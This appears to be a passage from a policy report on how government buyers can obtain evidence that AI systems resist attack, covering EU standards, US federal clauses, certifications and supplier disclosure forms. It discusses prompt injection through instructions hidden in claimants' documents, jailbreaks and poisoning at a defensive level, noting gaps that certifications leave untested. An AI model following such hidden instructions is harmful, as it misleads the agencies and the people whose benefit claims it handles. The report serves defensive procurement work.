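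The measures have to be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, but the law firm Lewis Silkin observed in 2024 that the Act gave little indication of what "appropriate" meant. Owotogbe and colleagues note that the Act does not itself specify how to audit robustness, and that suppliers who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

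CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to fill in the detail. The draft *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, May 2026) has a verification chapter with clauses on poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. Of the standards discussed here, it would deal most directly with how to attack a system and judge the result.

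A system that conforms to the draft may still be vulnerable to some attacks. The introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. It also allows a supplier to use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the supplier justifies this in its documentation. The draft covers some threats in more detail than others. It divides its measures against data poisoning into five parts (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), but covers threats related to generative models in a single clause of about a page.

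A buyer still needs its own threat model because the draft's definitions cover different ranges of attacks. The draft defines an "adversarial example" as an input with a small change from what is typical or expected, which excludes disguises such as wigs. Its definition of "model evasion" is broader and would include them, so the buyer should ask which of the two the supplier tested.

The public could comment on the German edition until 15 July 2026, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. The final text will become a harmonised standard only once the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law will then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. iTeh's catalogue lists the draft as not yet harmonised, and a certificate against the draft would not give a supplier that presumption.

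### Who checks a high-risk system, and from when?

For most high-risk uses, the supplier assesses its own system. The benefits assistant would probably fall into this group, because it helps a public authority decide what people are entitled to. The supplier compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, and no outside body has to check the work first. The Act entitles the agency to instructions for use that state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the supplier tested the system against. The agency should ask for these before it signs the contract.

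Biometric systems are the main exception. Their suppliers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. More biometric systems therefore need outside assessment while the standards are missing, and suppliers could opt out of it by applying the standards once they are available.

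If the supplier's tests don't satisfy a notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. When all other reasonable means have failed, it can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. Few public buyers could negotiate such access themselves.

AI in a medical device or another regulated product generally goes through that product's existing approval process, which may involve an outside assessor.

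The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, the Act as passed in 2024 gives suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes. An agency that signs a five-year contract today should therefore require the supplier to comply by the relevant date at the supplier's own expense.

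General-purpose models, such as the one behind the benefits assistant, come under different rules. CYS's *Conformity Assessment for High Risk AI system providers* (2026), a set of slides from Cyprus's standards body, lists conformity assessment as a duty for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must carry out and document adversarial testing to find large-scale risks to society. The results may give an agency no information about how the assistant handles instructions hidden in a payslip.

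A new EU programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU, according to *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026).

### American controls, authorisations and audits

Federal agencies select security measures from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls for information systems in general. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by adding controls, removing others and filling in details. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI that cover generative systems, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and the work of developers.

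An overlay for agents might apply the existing control on least privilege to the tools that a model can call. An assessor could then read the permission settings, interview the administrator and attempt a forbidden action. The catalogue also has a control for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. An overlay could extend this control to prompt injection, but the agency would still have to decide how many successful attacks to tolerate. A contract that cites an overlay should name the version and state whether it is a draft.

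FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, draws on the same catalogue. On its traditional route, an independent assessor checks the service against a set of controls (more than 300 at the middle of its three levels) and carries out penetration tests. A federal agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The tests concentrate on conventional attacks, such as phishing the supplier's staff or crossing from one customer's account into another's, so an AI service could pass them all and still follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

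In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI chat services for everyday use by federal staff. The conditions for priority included central log-in, role-based access and keeping each agency's data separate. These protections are useful, especially against leaks, but the conditions don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

Buyers can also misjudge the boundary of the authorisation. A contractor may build an assistant on a model hosted by an authorised cloud platform and describe it as "running on FedRAMP-authorised infrastructure". This can be true even if nobody has assessed the contractor's own prompts, tools and permissions.

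Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). They may help buyers elsewhere understand a developer's practices better. But an agency usually buys a product that another company built on the developer's model, and an audit of the developer does not examine that product.

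### Could Common Criteria or a national scheme certify a model?

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international system for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The supplier writes a "security target", which describes the threats and the product's defences against them. A licensed laboratory checks the design and documents, then attacks the product with a level of skill and resources that depends on the certificate sought. A national body reviews the work and issues the certificate. This process is close to testing a robustness claim, and biometric products have already gone through it.

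Common Criteria is a poor fit for language models, partly because there is no complete list of jailbreaks for a laboratory to test. It also rates attacks by the time and expertise they require, but once a jailbreak that took an expert three weeks to find is posted online, a beginner can use it in a minute. An evaluation can take many months, and the developer may have replaced the model before the laboratory finishes.

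The software around the model is much easier to certify than the model itself. A security target could state that the benefits assistant's account can open only the current claim, whatever the model outputs. A laboratory could test this without deceiving the model, and the certificate would still apply if the model were replaced.

Such a certificate could have legal value in Europe. The EU already has a cybersecurity certification scheme based on Common Criteria, called EUCC. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate for the permission software alone would therefore support only part of the supplier's case.

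Germany and France also have faster schemes, BSZ and CSPN, in which a laboratory attacks a product for a fixed time, much like the 20 working days that the benefits agency gave its tester. The certificate would clearly mean that a licensed laboratory spent a set number of days attacking the product and found no serious weakness. To use such a scheme for AI assistants, the national agency would have to accept them as a product type and agree a method with the laboratories. One possible starting point is a February 2025 ETSI test methodology for machine learning systems, listed in *Certification and evaluation* by KIOS, a research centre at a Cypriot university.

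Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also has a catalogue for AI, the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), published in 2021. It includes criteria on testing a model's robustness against attack. The supplier runs the tests, and an auditor, typically from an accounting firm, reports on whether the supplier met the criteria. The auditor can assess the controls on a single date or check that they worked over a period of months, which is more useful for a service that keeps changing. In either case, the buyer should ask for the full report and check which attacks the supplier tried.

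### What is a process certificate worth?

Process certificates reduce duplicated work between agencies. If 40 agencies each spend five days questioning the same supplier, they use 200 days of staff time, much of it on the same questions. One audit can cover most of those questions, and every agency can read the result. An agency without machine learning staff can confirm in minutes that a certificate is valid, but might not be able to tell a good red-team report from a bad one.

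A process certificate also provides evidence about the supplier's conduct after delivery, when the agency depends on the supplier to notice new attacks, test updates, keep logs and report incidents. An auditor can check whether the supplier has done these things for its existing customers.

The main argument against process certificates is that people read too much into them. When ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, the chair of the committee responsible said that organisations could have "full confidence in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". Purchasing officers are more likely to see that announcement than provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard, which states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

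Treating a certificate as evidence that a product resists attack can change who wins a contract. Suppose an agency gives ten points for security to any bidder with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and none to the others. Between two otherwise equal bids, the certified bidder would win even if hidden instructions fooled its product in 30% of claims and the uncertified bidder's product in only 1%. The rule also favours large companies, which can more easily afford the audit, and gives bidders a reason to spend money on the certificate instead of the defence.

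The supplier usually chooses and pays the certification body, which gives that body some reason to be lenient, although accreditation limits this. Skilled assessors may also be scarce. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses the challenges facing the UK's AI assurance market and how the government might support good assessors.

A process certificate seems to be one reasonable way for a bidder to show competence, provided that the agency accepts equivalent evidence from smaller firms, but it should earn no points for resistance to attack. To decide whether any other certificate deserves such points, the agency can ask what result would have made the assessor refuse it. Five successful attacks on 1,000 claims would have been enough to fail the agency's own acceptance test. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might refuse a certificate over a missing risk assessment or a neglected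 procedure, but not over the attack success rate alone.

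## What do government purchasing rules require, and what do suppliers disclose?

Since most certificates don't measure resistance to attack, a public body has to get that evidence through its contract. The newest US federal clause gives agencies useful rights to test a language model, suspend it and be told when its safeguards weaken. But this clause and the other main purchasing rules don't set a measurable level of resistance, and a supplier's disclosures make up for this only if the buyer asks precise questions.

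### When the US clause applies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US federal government can use. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued clause 552.239-7001 in late September 2026 in memo RGO-2026-01. The clause is a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, can choose whether to add it to existing ones, so an agency with an older contract may not have the rights it provides.

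The clause covers purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and similar products. It applies only when the language model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026). The clause would therefore apply to a benefits agency's assistant that reads claimants' documents. It normally wouldn't apply to a consultant who uses a chatbot internally to draft a report, unless the contracting officer decided otherwise.

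The clause does not cover face matchers, malware detectors or other systems without a language model, so an agency that buys one has to negotiate its own right to test it for spoofing or evasion.

Where the clause does apply, it overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through terms of service. This helps testers, because AI companies' standard terms often forbid customers from trying to bypass a model's safeguards.

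### Testing, suspension and notice

Zava (2026) examines several of the clause's paragraphs from a buyer's point of view in a technology management blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The table combines that account with those of Will and Wiley.

| Subject | What the agency gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The right to run automated assessments on the system its staff use | The contractor need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools |
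| Suspension | The right to stop using the model at any time | The agency needs another way to do the work |
| Weakened safeguards | Notice within seven calendar days | The period starts when the contractor identifies the change |
| Violation of the clause | Notice within 72 hours | A successful attack may not be a violation |
| Replacement of a model | Access to both models for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The contractor need only make "reasonable efforts" |
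| Agents | A summary of recorded actions and sources | The summary covers only what the system records |

The testing right is probably the most valuable, because it applies to the product as the contractor has set it up for the agency, including its prompts, filters and permissions. The government may assess "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. However, the right is limited to "automated" testing, and people find attacks that software misses. An agency that wants a human red team should write that into its order.

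The right to suspend became stronger during drafting. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which suggested that the agency had to identify a performance problem first. The final wording has no such condition, so an agency that suspects an attack can switch the model off before it has proof.

The seven-day notice applies to material changes that weaken guardrails, increase bias, or make answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. Suppose a contractor adjusts a filter on 1 March, and a monthly test on 28 March shows that the filter now misses more hidden instructions. The contractor then has until 4 April, 34 days after the change, to tell the agency. A contractor that never tests its filter may never find the problem, so the agency should also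 require a security test before each change takes effect.

The 72-hour notice covers material violations of the clause, such as misuse of government data. If an outsider jailbreaks a chatbot without getting any data, the contractor may not have violated the clause. An agency that wants to hear about successful attacks should require reports of them separately.

The period for comparing an old model with its replacement leaves little time for adaptive testing. The benefits agency's acceptance test allowed 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, to develop attacks. With a 30-day window, the tester would have about two days left to run them on 1,000 claims. A 15-day window would end before the attacks were ready. The agency could start with attacks saved from earlier tests or negotiate a longer period.

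When another company controls the model, the contractor must pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that used all five days would have told its agency on 7 October, 54 days before the retirement. The benefits agency would have had enough time for its test, but only because Anthropic gave two months' notice.

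For agents, the contractor must supply a summary of intermediate steps, the sources retrieved and the choice of model for each step, as far as the system performs and records them. Such a record could help an investigator trace a prompt injection to the document that contained it. If the system lacks a required capability when the agency awards the contract, the clause allows the contractor to use best efforts to build it and provide an interim substitute. An agency that depends on these records should therefore inspect a sample before signing the contract.

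### No pass mark for resistance

The numbers that Will, Wiley and Zava report from the clause are deadlines and a limit on liability. They report no attack success rate and mention no threat model. A product could apparently comply with the clause even if attacks using hidden instructions succeeded in 30% of cases, provided it had always been that vulnerable.

This omission also makes the seven-day notice harder to enforce. Suppose attacks on an assistant succeed on three of 1,000 claims at acceptance and nine of 1,000 after an update. The contractor could argue that the difference was immaterial or due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out chance. The agency can prevent this argument by attaching a test to its order and stating which result triggers a notice.

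A pass mark also affects what the agency can do after a bad test result. The clause as it stands lets the agency suspend the model. But to get its money back or make the supplier pay for a correction, the agency may have to show that the supplier broke a promise, and "safety" alone is a vague promise.

### From the March draft to the final clause

The clause began as GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a nine-page draft that applied to all purchases of AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it would have set requirements for the origin of AI, intellectual property, data use, changes to systems and performance. GSA had planned to add it quickly in an update to its Schedule, a catalogue of contracts open to many agencies. After requests from industry, GSA left the clause out of that update and gave people until 3 April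 to comment, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

Suppliers criticised the draft's broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited licence it gave the government, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The ban covered even open-source data and research. On 17 June, GSA published a second draft that covers only language models. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists several protections that the second draft added for contractors. For example, the duty to provide documents exempts trade secrets, and contractors get a chance to correct a breach before GSA ends a contract for cause.

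| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products | March: AI in general; June: language models that process government data | Language models that the government buys, not those a contractor uses only internally |
| Foreign origin | March: ban on foreign components; June: agencies to favour US-controlled models | Fewer duties for fully open models and open-source components |
| Subcontractors | June: duties depend on the company's role | Duties apply to companies that handle government data |
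| Checks on subcontractors | June: "due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Political content | June: "unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |

Narrowing the clause from AI in general to language models made it easier to apply, but the clause no longer covers the systems for which testers have the best-developed methods, such as face checks.

Suppliers' most persuasive objection was about being held responsible for other companies' models. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft's duties applied to developers and service providers with no direct contract with the government. BSA, a software industry group, wanted to limit the clause to developers of language models because many service providers probably could not comply.

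The objection is fair for weights and training data, which an integrator (a company that builds a product on another company's model) may never see. It is weaker for security as a whole, because the integrator usually writes the prompts, connects the tools and sets the permissions. It can therefore test the finished product and limit what the model can do if an attacker manipulates it. Exempting integrators would leave nobody responsible for that part of the system. GSA's final version keeps the main contractor responsible for implementing the clause, but lets it pass duties on according to who handles government data, much as Nvidia had proposed.

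### The exemption for open models

The clause distinguishes three kinds of open product. A fully open model's design, weights, code and datasets are available for public inspection. An open-weight model has public weights, but the developer has not released the training code and data. An open-LLM component is free, open-source software that anyone may study, change and pass on.

Contractors don't have to pass the requirements on foreign origin and control down the supply chain for fully open models or open-source components, but this exemption doesn't cover open-weight models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the June draft, including over the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the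 duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know that a government contractor is using it, so the contractor has no practical way to make the developer accept new terms.

The distinction between fully open and open-weight models concerns what outsiders can inspect about a model's origin, which is only indirectly related to how well it resists attack. Both kinds have public weights, so a tester can compare hashes, scan for backdoors and run white-box attacks on either. An agency worried about a particular open model should ask for those checks whether or not the exemption applies.

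### Reactions to the final wording

The clause's treatment of political content provoked the strongest reactions. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed that phrase from most of the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) and called the original requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

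Contractors may still have to provide documents and test methods related to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supports tests for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much better, but warns that an official could still use its broad wording to put political pressure on a supplier.

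A similar criticism applies to security, because a government with an unlimited right to suspend a product and no agreed measure of failure could use a weak security result as a pretext for suspension. Publishing the test method and pass mark in advance would make such misuse easier to detect and would protect suppliers whose products pass.

The academic and civil-society comments had some effect. According to Alston & Bird's account of GSA's July listening session, officials asked for specific proposals they could use. Tillipman proposed a three-part test for deciding when records of how officials use AI need protection, and GSA adopted a very similar definition. Under it, a contractor has to protect usage records that reveal how the government works, even if they do so only in combination. Logs of an agency's security tests could be covered, since an attacker might combine them to learn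 which weaknesses the agency had found.

Industry remains divided over GSA's proposed rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, welcomed many improvements but thinks some terms could still keep companies out of the federal market. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

### Other US rules

GSA based its first draft on memo M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo covers how agencies should buy AI, including how to protect their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and monitor performance during the contract. Its companion, M-25-21, requires testing before an agency deploys AI in "high-impact" uses, which include many decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Neither memo sets a maximum attack success rate, so a high-impact system could pass a pre-deployment test that includes no attacks.

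A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 to carry out the order on unbiased AI. Under it, agencies ask suppliers of language models for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model or system card. A card can contain useful results from attacks on the model, but these don't cover the assistant that a contractor has built on it.

Congress addressed attacks more directly in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to write a policy on the security of its AI systems, and lists threats that include prompt injection, jailbreaks, model tampering and model extraction. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI that the department buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, and allows for requirements on contractors. The act's list of threats would be a good start for a threat model, but officials must still decide how much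 access to assume an attacker has, how many attempts to test and how many successes to accept.

### European, British and Australian terms

In March 2025 a group of procurement experts supported by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. In the high-risk version, the supplier promises the buyer that it will meet the AI Act's duties, including the Article 15 duty to resist attack. Much of the technical detail is left to annexes, where the buyer and supplier can record the agreed measures and performance levels.

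A buyer can put a threat model and pass mark in such an annex, so the European clauses suit a robustness claim better than GSA's do. A buyer gains little by copying general wording from the Act into the annex. The model clauses leave matters such as acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so the buyer must state there what happens if the system fails its test.

Britain relies mostly on guidance. Besides the 2020 guidelines, a procurement policy note provides optional questions that buyers can use to find out whether bidders used AI to write their tenders or intend to use it in delivering a service. A truthful "yes" tells the buyer where AI is involved, but the buyer has to ask further questions to learn whether anyone has attacked the system.

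Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for government buyers, with separate clauses for suppliers that use AI while providing a service and suppliers that develop an AI system for an agency. This separation is useful for security because buyers can check different things in each case. An agency can demand a test version of a system it has commissioned, but it may have no access to a tool that an accounting firm uses internally. Buyers can supplement these clauses with the Australian Signals Directorate's supply-chain questions.

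IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers how public bodies define the problem, seek and evaluate bids, negotiate the contract and monitor the result. A buyer that follows it is more likely to involve a security specialist before publishing the tender, while the requirements can still change. The standard can't specify what level of attack success is acceptable for a particular service.

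### What to ask on a disclosure form

Many public bodies can't run their own tests and depend on what suppliers tell them. The GovAI Coalition is a group of mainly local US public agencies that began in San José, California. (It is separate from the research organisation GovAI.) Suppliers fill in the coalition's standard form, the AI FactSheet, to describe a product, including its training data and performance.

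A supplier's answer about training data matters most for assessing the risk of poisoning, because a buyer that doesn't know which datasets the supplier used can't ask who could have altered them.

A supplier's answer about performance may cover only ordinary accuracy, which is easier to measure than resistance to attack and more attractive to advertise. A supplier may also leave the answer blank because it regards its results as confidential, or because it bought the model from a company that provided no results, so a blank doesn't show that the product is weak.

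The wording of the question can make a large difference. To "How do you protect the system against attack?", a supplier can truthfully answer, "We carry out regular red-teaming and follow industry best practice." That answer gives the buyer nothing to compare or check. A better question asks for the latest test's date, product version, attacker's access, number of attempts and number of successes. An invented answer might be:

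> In October 2026 an outside tester attacked release 2.2 for 15 days. The tester could read the prompts but not the weights. Hidden instructions changed the draft award in 11 of 500 claims, with up to ten attempts per claim. Release 2.3, now on sale, has not been tested.

This supplier has admitted a 2.2% attack success rate and an untested release, and a buyer with a badly designed scoring system might rank it below the supplier that promised best practice. Buyers can avoid penalising honesty by giving no credit for general assurances and treating "no test" as a missing answer, not as zero successful attacks. They can also require the supplier to repeat its statement in the contract. If the product then does much worse in the buyer's own test, the supplier has broken a contractual promise.

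The buyer's staff must also act on the answers. If an incomplete form never delays an award, suppliers have little reason to complete it. A small authority could start by requiring complete answers only for systems that outsiders can influence, such as public chatbots and assistants that read applications.

### Can buyers regulate AI by contract?

Governments that rely on purchasing terms in effect ask each buyer to act as a regulator. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argued against this approach in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of UK policy. In his view, public buyers lack the digital skills to set and enforce the necessary standards, and an independent authority should oversee the public sector's use of AI.

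The technical work in this field supports the criticism about skills. To judge a bid for a document-reading assistant, an official would have to notice if a 0% attack success rate came from fixed attacks, if the tests covered an earlier release, or if a certificate covered only the supplier's procedures. A purchasing officer who buys everything from office furniture to software can't be expected to do this without help.

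Buyers may also lack leverage. Zava recommends the structure of GSA's clause to private companies but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A town that spends $20,000 a year on a chatbot is unlikely to persuade a large developer to change its standard terms or let a tester inspect the weights. Even GSA had to weaken several duties to "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" over two rounds of comments, although some of its original demands were impractical and it kept a broad right to suspend a model.

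Central purchasing can give small buyers more influence. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that in October 2026 GSA expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40% discount on usage of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. A central buyer that can negotiate prices for the whole government could also ask for test access, attack results and advance notice of changes. The discount doesn't show that suppliers would agree to these requests, because a lower price may bring them more customers while a published attack rate may drive some away.

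Sharing tests can lower costs and give agencies access to more skilled testers. Suppose 25 agencies want assistants built on the same model. If each pays $80,000 for a separate red team, they spend $2 million. They could instead share a $300,000 test of the model and common software, then spend $20,000 each on testing their own prompts, documents and permissions, for a total of $800,000. The shared team could also be more skilled than one most agencies could afford alone. Each agency would still need its own tests because attack success rates also depend on the prompts and software around the model.

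Central arrangements also create security risks. If all 25 agencies use the same assistant, one successful attack may work against all of them, and a mistake by the shared tester affects every buyer. The agencies can reduce the damage by keeping separate accounts and permissions and agreeing to report attacks to one another. A central team should share its method with the agencies so that their own specialists can look for gaps.

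An independent authority could go further than a purchasing body by setting minimum requirements for suppliers that refuse to negotiate. But it would need the testers and attack methods that individual buyers lack. Officials would also still have to decide how much harm each service can tolerate, because a system that might wrongly award benefits shouldn't have the same pass mark as a library chatbot that might give a wrong answer. Buyers would therefore keep some responsibility for security, though they would have better evidence and more bargaining power than they would alone.
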